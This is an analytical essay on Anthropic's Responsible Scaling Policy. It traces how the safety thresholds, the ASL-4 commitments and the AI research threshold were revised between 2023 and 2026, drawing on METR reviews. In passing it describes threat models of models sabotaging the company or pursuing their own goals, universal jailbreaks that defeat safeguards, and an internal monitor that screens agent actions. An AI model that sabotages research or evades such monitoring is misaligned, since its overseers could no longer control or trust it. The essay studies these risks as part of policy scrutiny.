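The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, found similar problems in the parts Anthropic had defined. In March 2024, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues compared the policy with British government guidance in *Responsible Scaling*. They called the policy a "commendable first step" and praised its commitment to pause, but thought its thresholds were too vague for anyone to verify, because two experts could easily disagree about whether a model had significantly increased the risk of catastrophic misuse.

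They were more critical of the ASL-4 sketch, which set the threshold at the point where AI becomes the main source of risk in some area. They objected that this threshold moves whenever the non-AI risk changes. If advances in biotechnology raised the yearly chance of a bioweapons disaster without AI to 10%, AI would have to add another 10% before ASL-4 applied. A company could also choose whichever estimate of the non-AI risk suited it best.

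The authors proposed that companies start with the amount of risk that society will tolerate, as other dangerous industries do. For accidents that kill at least 1,000 people, the most lenient limit they found was a yearly chance of one in 10,000, which a British safety regulator set in 1991 and later made ten times stricter. The strictest was one in 10 billion, for hazardous facilities in the Czech Republic. They tentatively suggested putting the ASL-4 threshold between these limits and the ASL-3 threshold a hundred times lower, with both measuring risk before any safeguards. They also cited an estimate that the yearly chance of a bioweapons disaster of this size without AI is above 1%. If that is right, the risk from AI could reach a hundred times the most lenient limit before AI became the main source of risk.

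Campos made much the same proposal. He noted that Anthropic had called certain dangers "unlikely" without explaining whether this meant one in ten or one in a thousand. He answered the objection that nobody can estimate such likelihoods by saying that nuclear engineers began estimating how likely rare failures were in the 1970s, when they had little experience of them, and that doing so made them more careful.

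The missing data that Karnofsky pointed to is a serious problem for this proposal. A figure of one in 10,000 for a model that nobody has built would be mostly opinion, however exact it looks, and a company that wanted to soften its rule could lower its estimate without changing the limit. Anderson-Samways and colleagues admitted that very low probabilities are hard to measure. They wanted qualitative thresholds alongside the numbers and thought that a government or industry body should ultimately set both. Campos wanted an independent body to choose the forecasters.

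Even so, the acceptable level of risk is the part of a safety level that a company can most easily write early. How much risk the public should bear doesn't depend on whether the next model turns out to be better at biology or at hacking. The arguments for waiting are about what people will learn from future models, which won't include how many deaths are acceptable.

Anderson-Samways and colleagues also suggested a middle option between defining a level fully and leaving it undefined. A company could name the dangers it considered most important and promise to publish its assessment of them by a particular date. Anthropic had instead tied its deadline for defining ASL-4 to a capability. This ensures that the definition comes before the models that need it, but the deadline has no fixed date, and the company gets less time to write the definition if progress is faster than expected.

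### What law and economics add

Lawyers had long argued about a similar choice between rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule, whereas a law against driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (2012) distinguishes the two by when their details are supplied. Lawmakers supply the details of a rule when they issue it, and courts supply those of a standard after people have acted. How detailed the law should be is a separate matter, so a rule can be very simple and a standard can become very complicated once courts have applied it.

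*Rules versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argues that the choice between rules and standards depends largely on costs. Rules usually cost more to write. Standards usually cost more to use, because people have to guess what a court would call reasonable, and the court then has to decide. A rule is therefore worth writing when it will apply to many people, since the lawmaker pays to write it only once. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow the law if they can find out cheaply what a rule requires than if a court will decide afterwards.

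Each safety level will apply to only a few companies and perhaps a few dozen models, which is a reason to wait before writing complicated details. But the companies need years to prepare, and they can't prepare for requirements that nobody has written. Anthropic planned to write the details for ASL-4 before training an ASL-4 model, which is early enough if they only need to guide training, but might be much too late if they also need to guide building the security for that model.

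Kaplow's setting also differs greatly from Anthropic's. A legislature that leaves the meaning of "reasonable" open leaves a court to decide it, whereas Anthropic left ASL-4 for itself to define.

Leaving later levels undefined might go badly even if a company is honest, for a reason the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). They showed that a government can announce the best possible plan, keep the same goals, learn nothing new, and still want to abandon the plan later.

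One of their examples is a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody built houses there, so it announces that it won't build any flood defences. If people believe the announcement, they build elsewhere. But once there are houses on the plain, the government's best option is to protect them. People expect this, so they build there anyway, and the government ends up paying for the defences. It would have done better if it had been unable to change its mind.

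A promise to pause has the same structure. Much of its benefit comes early, when it reassures employees and regulators and perhaps persuades other companies to make the same promise. By the time a model is close to the threshold, the company has already received these benefits and now faces the losses from pausing. It may conclude that a softer rule is best overall, even if it cares about safety as much as it did before. So I don't think it helps much to ask whether a company's leaders are trustworthy, since Kydland and Prescott's government faces the same problem even though it has good intentions throughout.

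Their remedy was to make rules slow to change except in emergencies. For instance, a legislature could pass economic rules that took effect two years later. An AI company could adopt a milder version in which stricter rules took effect immediately and looser ones after a year. This would protect good early rules from people who later wanted to weaken them, but it would also protect bad ones, and Karnofsky expected many early rules to be bad.

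### An example with numbers

The dispute therefore depends on how likely an early rule is to be wrong, how likely a company is to soften a late one, and how much harm each mistake does. Suppose Alder expects to build a model that needs a new safety level. The numbers below are invented, and harm is measured in months of delay, so a harm of 12 is as bad as delaying the model for a year.

If Alder writes the whole level now, there is a 50% chance that it gets something important wrong and loses 12 months building the wrong safeguards and replacing them, so the expected loss is 6 months. If Alder waits until a warning-sign evaluation triggers, it will know what to write, but there is a 25% chance that it softens the rule to protect its launch. A softer rule makes a catastrophe more likely. If that added risk is as bad as 20 months of delay, the expected loss from waiting is equivalent to 5 months,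 so waiting is slightly better.

This comparison leaves out the time needed to build the safeguards. Suppose they take 18 months and the evaluation gives 2 months' warning, roughly the worst case under Anthropic's 2023 buffer. If Alder starts building them when the evaluation triggers, the rule requires a 16-month pause. There is a 75% chance that Alder hasn't softened the rule and does pause, so the expected pause is 12 months. Including it raises the total for waiting to 17, almost three times the total for writing everything immediately.

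Alder could also write the level in two parts. It would set the goals now, including how much risk is acceptable and which thieves the security must stop, and start building the security. It would write the detailed controls once the evaluation triggers. Goals are easier to get right, so suppose the chance of a serious mistake falls to 10%. Alder might still soften the details, but with the goals fixed this would do less harm, equivalent to 8 months of delay. The remaining work takes 3 months, so the pause lasts only one month.

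| What Alder does | Early mistake | Softening | Pause | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes everything now | 50% × 12 = 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Writes everything at the warning | 0 | 25% × 20 = 5 | 75% × 16 = 12 | 17 |
| Writes goals and starts security now, details at the warning | 10% × 12 = 1.2 | 25% × 8 = 2 | 75% × 1 = 0.75 | 3.95 |

The divided design does better on these numbers, mainly because it avoids the long pause. The example probably understates this advantage, because in it Alder is equally likely to soften the rule whether it faces a pause of one month or sixteen. The most debatable number is the 20, which is the weight given to a higher chance of mass death. Alder's managers might choose a lower number, since most of the people who would die don't work at Alder.

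The result changes if Alder has 18 months' warning of the model. No design would then lead to a pause, and waiting would cost only 5. The divided design would still cost less than waiting unless the chance of a serious mistake in Alder's goals were above 25%. Alder might, for instance, spend everything on stopping thieves and then find that the main danger was the model acting on its own.

The divided design also does badly if the details take a long time. If they take 12 months, the pause lasts ten and the total rises to 10.7, which is worse than writing everything now. This might be the situation Hubinger described, in which nobody yet knows how to show that a model is safe. But then Alder couldn't write a good rule now either. If its early rule were certain to be wrong, the total for writing everything now would be 12, and no design would do well.

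Finally, the table assumes that Alder can't weaken what it writes early. If its board could weaken an early rule as easily as a late one, every design would carry the full softening cost of 5. The total would then be 11 for writing everything now and about 7 for the divided design. The divided design would still have the lower total because weakening a goal on paper doesn't undo security that Alder has already built. But the board could also cancel the security work halfway through to save money, and Alder would then face a long pause again when the evaluation triggered.

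## What became of the promise to define ASL-4

Anthropic revised its policy three times between October 2024 and May 2025. In the second revision it withdrew its promise to define the ASL-4 evaluations before training an ASL-3 model. Less than two months later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected at ASL-3.

A company may change a rule because it has learned something, because the rule's burdens outweigh its benefits, or because the rule is about to stop it from doing something it wants to do. Outsiders can't see the motive, but they can see what reason the company gave, whether that reason was based on anything new, and how soon the old rule would have applied.

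### Version 2.0: a case for safety in place of fixed tests

Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a model that qualified for ASL-3 for any reason needed all the ASL-3 safeguards. The version that took effect on 15 October 2024 separated dangerous abilities from safeguards. An ASL became only a set of safeguards, divided into a security standard and a deployment standard, and a separate list of capability thresholds specified which standards each ability required. For example, a model that could automate AI research would need at least ASL-3 security but not necessarily the ASL-3 deployment standard. This made the policy more precise without obviously weakening it.

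Under the old autonomy test, a model that could handle tasks of two to eight hours reached ASL-3. That ability now became only a checkpoint, at which Anthropic would test further and "aim" to have ASL-3 security ready or nearly ready. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the original trigger to have some threshold while it studied the threats, and that it no longer believed these abilities called for ASL-3. Anthropic gave no evidence for this conclusion in the changelog. The change also removed the only ASL-3 trigger with a published passing score, since the 2023 policy contained no tests for misuse.

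Anthropic also stopped fixing its tests in advance. To keep a model under ASL-2, its staff now had to argue that the model was far enough below every threshold. They had to identify the most likely and most harmful ways to misuse it, and show by experiment that it lacked the necessary skills and that a realistic attacker couldn't draw them out with better prompts or extra training. They also had to forecast informally how much the model's scores would rise before the next round of tests. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would judge the argument and share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before release. If the argument failed, Anthropic would treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold.

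Anthropic said it made the change because preset tests can miss new dangers or trigger too early, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. The new rule was stricter in one respect, because doubt now counted against the model, whereas under the 2023 policy staff could decide that a triggered test was too cautious. But outsiders could no longer compare a model's score with a threshold that Anthropic had set before it knew the score.

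The ASL-3 safeguards became goals as well. Instead of requiring experts to fail after many dozens of hours, the 2024 version called for tests showing that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" information that would greatly help them. Anthropic left open how long testers should try and what counted as a pass, because both depend partly on how quickly it can notice and block an attack. The technical reasoning is good, since a way around the safeguards that works for one afternoon is of little use to someone who needs months of advice. But the new standard was also softer, and Anthropic would have to meet it within seven months.

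Anthropic wrote that it was still working on the ASL-4 thresholds and promised to check against them before deploying any model that needed ASL-3. The 2023 deadline had been earlier, before training continued past the point where the ASL-3 tests trigger. Another passage of the new version also made further training depend on the check, but a footnote allowed training to continue with ASL-3 security alone. Anthropic didn't mention the later deadline in its changelog and gave no reason for it.

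### Where Anthropic had fallen short

Alongside version 2.0, Anthropic published a review of how well it had followed the first version. It admitted four shortfalls and judged that all posed minimal risk.

Anthropic had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline because its teams were still improving their methods for drawing out the model's abilities. It had also replaced the sample autonomy tasks in the 2023 policy, although on one reading the policy required an amendment first. Some evaluations left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The fourth shortfall was that one domain lacked the sixfold buffer.

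The missing techniques were probably the most serious lapse, because a test that doesn't show what a model can do makes the model look safer than it is. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had underestimated its models by much, and began tracking such gaps systematically. For the other three shortfalls, it mostly changed the rules. It extended the three-month interval to six, stopped specifying particular tasks in the policy, and replaced the buffer with informal forecasts. It also promised to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year and to let employees report violations anonymously.

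The longer interval mainly affects improvements made after the main training, since Anthropic still tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute. It informally estimates that these improvements are worth a threefold increase in effective compute each year, or about 1.3-fold in three months and 1.7-fold in six, so somewhat more ability can now build up between tests. Anthropic said the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often at the expense of testing well. If so, the change saved real effort and may have made the results more reliable.

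Dropping the buffer is harder to defend. Anthropic had admitted that it couldn't measure a sixfold margin, but a company that doesn't know how far below the dangerous level its test triggers could instead make the test trigger earlier. Anthropic argued that the risk was small as long as abilities improved smoothly with scale, and acknowledged that it might need numerical predictions later.

### Version 2.1: the promise withdrawn

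On 31 March 2025 Anthropic added the missing thresholds. The first, CBRN-4, describes a model that substantially helps a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic defined substantial help as enough to bring a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists close to the level of a world-class state bioweapons programme. It expected such a model to need ASL-4 for both security and deployment.

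Anthropic also split its threshold for automated AI research in two. Despite its number, the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, requires only ASL-3 security, plus a written case explaining how Anthropic has dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. The higher one, AI R&D-5, requires ASL-4 security, which Anthropic thought might still not be enough.

In that version's changelog, Anthropic wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment to define the next level's evaluations. It promised instead to reconsider its list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, and to add any threshold for which the new safeguards would be too weak. It explained that thresholds don't naturally come in discrete levels, so the old commitment would add unnecessary complexity.

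This is true. A model might need ASL-4 security because of its skill at AI research but only ASL-2 because of its knowledge of weapons, so "the next level" has no single meaning for it. But that is a reason to reword the promise rather than withdraw it. Anthropic's list had only four thresholds, and it could have promised a warning-sign evaluation for each. The new thresholds added knowledge, but withdrawing the promise lowered a requirement, because Anthropic no longer had to write the ASL-4 tests into the policy. Seven weeks later, it released a model that would probably have made those tests due.

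Anthropic did become more explicit about safeguards, promising to describe those for each threshold as soon as feasible, and at the latest before training or deploying a model that reached it. But the new deadline could fall very late. Alder could keep a promise of this kind by describing its strictest security a week before needing it, and still have years of work left to build it.

### Version 2.2 and the release of Claude Opus 4

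Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4. In it, Anthropic narrowed the range of employees whom ASL-3 security must stop from stealing the weights. Anthropic had previously promised to deal with most insiders, excluding only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new version excludes every "sophisticated" insider, defined as anyone, regardless of skill, who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Alder's security would still have to stop an accountant who has no access and can't request it, but not an engineer who can.

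The excluded group could be large. In October 2024 Anthropic had described plans to end permanent high-level access to the weights and instead grant temporary access with a colleague's approval. Many of the people who work directly on the models might be able to request access under such a system.

Anthropic argued that the weapons danger at ASL-3 comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a prompting method that reliably defeats the protections) than through theft. The relatively few employees who could steal the model therefore add little to the risk. For AI R&D-4, Anthropic worried more about the model sabotaging the company from inside than about anyone stealing it.

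Greenblatt (2025), an AI safety researcher, objected in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* the day after the release that lowering the bar at the last minute "isn't how safety policies are supposed to work". He thought thieves might take a model for other reasons and that it could then spread widely, giving many people the unguarded access that Anthropic feared. He also pointed out that organised criminals, whom ASL-3 security must still stop, typically break in by hacking an employee and using that person's access. He worried that Anthropic's security had fallen short of the old standard when the company first found it couldn't rule out ASL-3, though he allowed that temporary measures might have kept the company compliant. He considered the immediate danger fairly small and most other companies' policies worse.

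This is the clearest case of Anthropic lowering a requirement just before it applied. The argument about jailbreaks may well be right, but Anthropic could have made it in October 2024, when it wrote the stricter rule for the same weapons threshold. It cited no new test or incident in May, though it may have learned by then how much the stricter controls would cost.

The release itself is better evidence for the policy. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) traces the decision to the launch of its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That model stayed below the weapons threshold but had improved on some of the biology tests, so Anthropic decided to protect its next and most advanced model at ASL-3 even if it hadn't yet established the need. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the tests, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had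 tried. All of Anthropic's earlier models had been at ASL-2 (Fortune, 2025).

In its announcement, Anthropic presented the step as a precaution that let it refine the protections before it needed them. Under version 2.0, however, it had to act as though a model had crossed a threshold if it couldn't show otherwise. The change from fixed tests to an argument favoured safety in this case, because Anthropic applied the stricter level while still uncertain, when a fixed test might have given it a passing score to rely on.

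The main new protection was a set of separate models that screen what users ask and what Claude answers, and block a narrow range of help with biological weapons. Anthropic also offered rewards to outsiders who found universal jailbreaks. To protect the weights, it limited how much data could leave its network and introduced two-person approval. Testers found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic said it had identified fixes for them. The 2023 rule would probably have required Anthropic to show before the release that experts failed once the fixes were in place. The 2024 goals gave more weight to finding and blocking jailbreaks after release.

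### Whether Anthropic broke its promise

On the day of the release, Obsolete reported that Anthropic had quietly abandoned the promise to define ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. After the article appeared, Anthropic objected that its current policy did define ASL-4 thresholds. Obsolete added this response and clarified that Anthropic had discussed the change in a PDF on its page of past policy versions.

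Anthropic stated the withdrawal plainly at the back of the policy and gave a reason, so it is too strong to say that it gave no public notice. But people who read only the summary on its website would not have learned that the promise was gone, because Anthropic described version 2.1 there as "minor updates" and mentioned the new commitment without the one it replaced.

The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time, and pointed to the approval process for amendments. Obsolete answered that Anthropic had designed this process itself. Obsolete added that the Trust should have appointed three of the board's five directors by November 2024, but Anthropic's website still listed only four directors.

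Hubinger, by then Anthropic's head of alignment stress-testing but speaking for himself, called the accusation false. He replied that the policy clearly specified the ASL-4 thresholds, naming CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4, and that Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4 for both before releasing it. He was right that Anthropic had a written ASL-4 threshold and tested the model against it. But AI R&D-4 was a poor example, since a model that reaches it needs only ASL-3 security, and the 2023 promise had covered evaluations as well as thresholds.

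Much of the disagreement comes from the word "define", which can refer to the threshold, the evaluation or the safeguards.

| Part of ASL-4 | What Anthropic promised in 2023 | What existed in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A definition before training an ASL-3 model | CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5, both in the policy |
| Evaluation | Warning-sign tests by the same deadline | Tests that Anthropic ran before the release, with no tests or passing scores fixed in the policy |
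| Safeguards | Included in the announcement but not in the detailed commitments | The aim of stopping state-level thieves, with details to follow |

The dispute is about whether Anthropic had committed itself to the CBRN-4 tests it used. If a policy names a test and a score, the company has to explain itself when a model exceeds that score. Otherwise, its staff can decide what a result means after seeing it, and outsiders have to trust that they judged it honestly.

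A reader of Obsolete's article asked whether Anthropic had technically kept its word, since it never established that Claude Opus 4 had reached ASL-3. This defence works for the loose version of the promise, to define ASL-4 "by the time we reach ASL-3", but not for the detailed version, which set the deadline at an ASL-3 warning sign. Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3, so the model would presumably have triggered any reasonable warning sign.

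A better defence of Anthropic is that it had withdrawn the promise before the release. The 2023 policy allowed amendments, and by May 2025 the policy required only that Anthropic have thresholds and check the model against them, which it did. This defence will not satisfy anyone who took the 2023 promise as a reason to trust Anthropic with later levels.

The lack of written safeguards probably matters more than the missing tests. Anthropic's 2023 sketch of ASL-4 was in some ways more detailed than its May 2025 policy, and the company had expected the security measures to take years to plan. If its next model had crossed the CBRN-4 threshold, Anthropic would have known it needed stronger protections, but it had not yet published a standard for them.

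## The AI research threshold: a definition revised as models approached it

The next threshold that Anthropic struggled to rule out concerned AI research. A model that helps to build its successors could bring every other dangerous ability closer and leave less time to prepare for each one. If each generation also speeds up work on the next, progress accelerates in a process called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has worded this threshold in six ways since 2023, and in November 2026 it told investors that it had met the latest wording.

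### Six wordings in three years

The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, records the reasons for most of the changes.

| Version | What counted | Reason Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Early signs that a model could copy itself and survive without human help | To have some threshold while it studied the threats |
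| 2.0, October 2024 | Autonomy became a checkpoint for more testing, and a new threshold covered models that significantly advance AI development | The old abilities didn't call for ASL-3, while faster AI research could outrun Anthropic's ability to assess new risks |
| 2.1, March 2025 | AI R&D-4: fully automating entry-level AI research. AI R&D-5: dramatically accelerating effective scaling | To clarify which thresholds needed more than ASL-3 |
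| 3.0, February 2026 | Compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Part of a complete rewrite of the policy |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Replacing the whole research staff, or doubling the rate of progress expected without significant AI help | Readers could take the February wording to mean doubling researchers' productivity |
| 3.4, July 2026 | As in April, but progress must also be double the fastest sustained rate seen without significant AI help | Steady or slowing progress should not count |

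Until October 2024, Anthropic had mentioned faster AI research only in its sketch of ASL-4. AI research then became the main concern, partly because Anthropic thought a model good at it might give early warning of models that could automate other sciences.

In its February 2026 rewrite of the policy, Anthropic dropped the entry-level threshold and kept something close to the higher one. It seems to have noticed the gap this left, because it now writes that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, may be sensible.

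Anthropic's website described the April change as a clarification that did not significantly alter the substance, although Anthropic acknowledged "some substantive changes" to this definition in the changelog. The February definition used progress between 2018 and 2024 as its baseline. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced that historical baseline with the progress Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, which nobody can observe.

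### What the July test measures

A company can meet the July definition by replacement or by acceleration. Replacement means its models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers for at most five times the cost. If Alder spends $200 million a year on research staff, a model that could do all their work for $1 billion a year would count. Alder would therefore reach the threshold well before it had any commercial reason to replace its researchers.

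Progress counts as acceleration only if Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to be improving at double the rate it would expect without significant AI help, and double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automated research or engineering, rather than more staff or computing, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. It must also seem likely that the trend would lead to even greater acceleration if it continued. In April it was enough that the trend "could" do so.

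Because growth compounds, doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly growth factor. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing and makes algorithms three times as efficient, so effective scale grows ninefold. To double that rate, a company must fit two such years into one, which means growing effective scale 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold.

In the same example, AI would have to triple the speed of algorithmic progress to double the speed of progress overall, because faster research improves algorithms much more directly than it increases the supply of chips. If computing still grows threefold, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient to bring the total to 81, which takes three years at the normal rate. This is one reason why doubling researchers' productivity doesn't meet the threshold. Another is that a researcher who writes code twice as fast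 may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

The result depends heavily on how much progress counts as a normal year. Anthropic estimated 35-fold yearly growth for 2018 to 2024. At that rate, two years of progress in one would mean growth of about 1,200-fold, so the change of yardstick in April may have made the threshold easier to reach.

### Why steady progress doesn't count

Suppose Alder's models used to improve by 10 points a year on some index. The easy improvements then run out, and Alder would manage only 5 points a year without AI, but with its models' help it still manages 10. Alder passes the comparison in the April wording because its progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI, but it fails the July comparison because it is improving no faster than before.

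Anthropic explains that it wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. If the slowdown and the help from AI keep cancelling each other out, Alder will gain 10 points again next year, and there is no reason to expect runaway improvement.

This makes sense as a definition of runaway progress, but Alder is still in a more dangerous position than before. It depends on its models for half of its progress, so a model with bad aims would have many chances to interfere with the research. A rival that stole the model could also speed up its own research. Anthropic has a separate threshold for models that could commit sabotage because people rely on them heavily, but its other thresholds don't obviously cover how much a stolen model could help another developer. The slowdown might also be temporary. If Alder found a new source of easy improvements, its pace could jump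 to 20 points a year with the models it already had.

### The evidence up to the autumn of 2026

The entry-level threshold was the first to cause Anthropic difficulty. In October 2025, as practice for the duties that threshold would bring, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote a report on the risk that Anthropic's models would take harmful actions on their own. They judged the risk very low but not negligible, and METR reviewed their work.

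On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the entry-level threshold. It repeated a warning from the system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models) for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 that confidently ruling out the threshold was getting harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Because of this uncertainty, it had promised to write a sabotage report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

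Two weeks later the rewrite took effect and removed the entry-level threshold. Anthropic still has to do most of the work attached to it, since it must now discuss sabotage in regular Risk Reports that cover all its public models. But it no longer has to decide whether a model can do the job of a junior researcher, which had become hard to rule out by then.

In mid-August Anthropic published its second Risk Report, which rated the danger from automated research as low. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Claude was by then writing a large majority of the code in Anthropic's products, and the company considered its research significantly faster as a result, though not yet twice as fast. Webull, an investing platform, reported that Anthropic had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests had begun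 to saturate. Models do so well on a saturated test that it no longer registers improvement, so a company can't use it to show that a new model is still below the threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR had read an unredacted copy of the report. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) explains that METR calculated from the private figures that progress had sped up 1.97 times, and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed the threshold.

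Replacement looked much further off. In August, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research work, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while people oversaw it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area that Anthropic measured.

METR's larger investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic provided data on training and computing, the scores of unreleased models, and interviews with staff. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, METR found that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the figures). Overall, METR estimated that the pace had roughly doubled,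 though it thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times.

Anthropic gave lower estimates in its system cards, with a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in the card for Haiku 5.5, as thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's figure is higher than the Haiku card's because it includes models that Anthropic hadn't released. The last column below converts each estimate into the terms of the policy's example, treating the speed-up as if it applied to effective scale.

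| Estimate | Speed-up | Growth in a year, if a normal year is 9x |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 card | at least 1.5 | at least 27x |
| Haiku 5.5 card | 1.7 | 42x |
| METR, benchmark index | 1.9 | 65x |
| METR, from the private August figures | 1.97 | 76x |
| The threshold | 2 | 81x |

No one can measure AI progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold in July was a matter of judgement, even though the definition contains a number.

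The answer also depends on what the current pace is compared with. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the old pace was 1 and the current pace is 1.9, AI accounts for about 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without AI the pace would be about 1.18, and the current pace is only 1.6 times that. On a strict reading, the policy requires double the rate expected without AI. Anthropic would need a pace of about 2.7 to meet that if AI's share stayed at 80%, which is inside METR's range but well above its best guess.

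Someone who compares the current pace with the old trend instead would put Anthropic almost exactly at the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not giving its official view, read METR's report and Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed it.

METR also had doubts about the data. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much models have improved. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. This second doubt has mattered more since July, because the definition now requires a comparison with the fastest sustained progress, not just the most recent. METR gave little weight to polls in which employees guessed that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, because people had answered quickly and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole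 company by the same amount.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle these questions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster (his full statement is in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). He may well be right, which makes this threshold awkward, because the best evidence that a company has learned to speed up AI research also shows others how to do it.

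### The November determination

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn and had to describe its risks in a prospectus. Zinner compares three versions. In the original, filed on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In the amended version of 2 November, it admitted that this had already occurred and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic wrote that it had determined the threshold was met "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

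The day before, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to act on a doubling that it expects but hasn't yet observed. This provision serves part of the purpose of the old sixfold buffer. Benchmark scores show how fast research was going when a company built its latest models, so a company that waits for them to confirm a doubling will find out late. But a forecast is even harder to check than a measurement. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them, and the material it removed from METR's report included forecasts.

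Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The news spread more widely after the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news item on that story, adds that the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against reckless AI development, condemned the company for racing towards AI that can build itself.

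### What meeting the threshold required

The July policy was still in force when Anthropic made its determination. It contains a list of plans and some conditional commitments for a company that reaches the research threshold, but no automatic pause.

Some of the plans were already well advanced. By April, Anthropic had launched the ambitious research projects it had promised on protecting its models from the world's best-equipped attackers. It had also promised an internal method of finding jailbreaks that would outperform all the participants in its public reward scheme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal for its protections against chemical and biological weapons on 6 October, almost three months early.

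Anthropic's most demanding plan may be "eyes on everything", under which it would log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It had part of this system by August, when about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on its most-used internal platform. A monitor checked each action before it happened and blocked roughly one decision in 47,000. Another system flagged transcripts afterwards, and human reviewers saw about 50 high-priority cases a week. This monitoring is substantial, but it covers the main platform and doesn't yet extend to all critical AI development.

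Anthropic must also obtain a full outside review of any Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information important for judging the risk. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the research threshold. In November, however, Anthropic determined that its pace and its future models met the threshold, and explicitly did not base this on its current models. It could therefore argue that no existing model is highly capable and that the requirement doesn't apply yet. METR's review of one section of the August report was a step towards a full review, which has to cover every section.

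Under a different commitment, Anthropic must delay development and release as needed if it has built or will soon build a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. The delay lasts until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether it is in this situation. A similar commitment applies if every competitor at this level can make a strong safety argument, but determining that requires even more knowledge of other companies.

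The policy's recommendations for the whole industry, which don't bind Anthropic, are much stricter at this threshold. They include security that even a leading state would be unlikely to defeat and controls that even a company's chief executive couldn't get around. Anthropic's own threshold sets no speed limit, but in November the company's chief executive asked for legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

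### Learning from real cases or moving the line

Some of this history supports the argument for waiting to define the threshold until models approach it. Anthropic couldn't have known in 2023 that models would saturate its tests before it could determine whether they had crossed the threshold, or that the hardest part would be separating AI's contribution from everything else that speeds up research.

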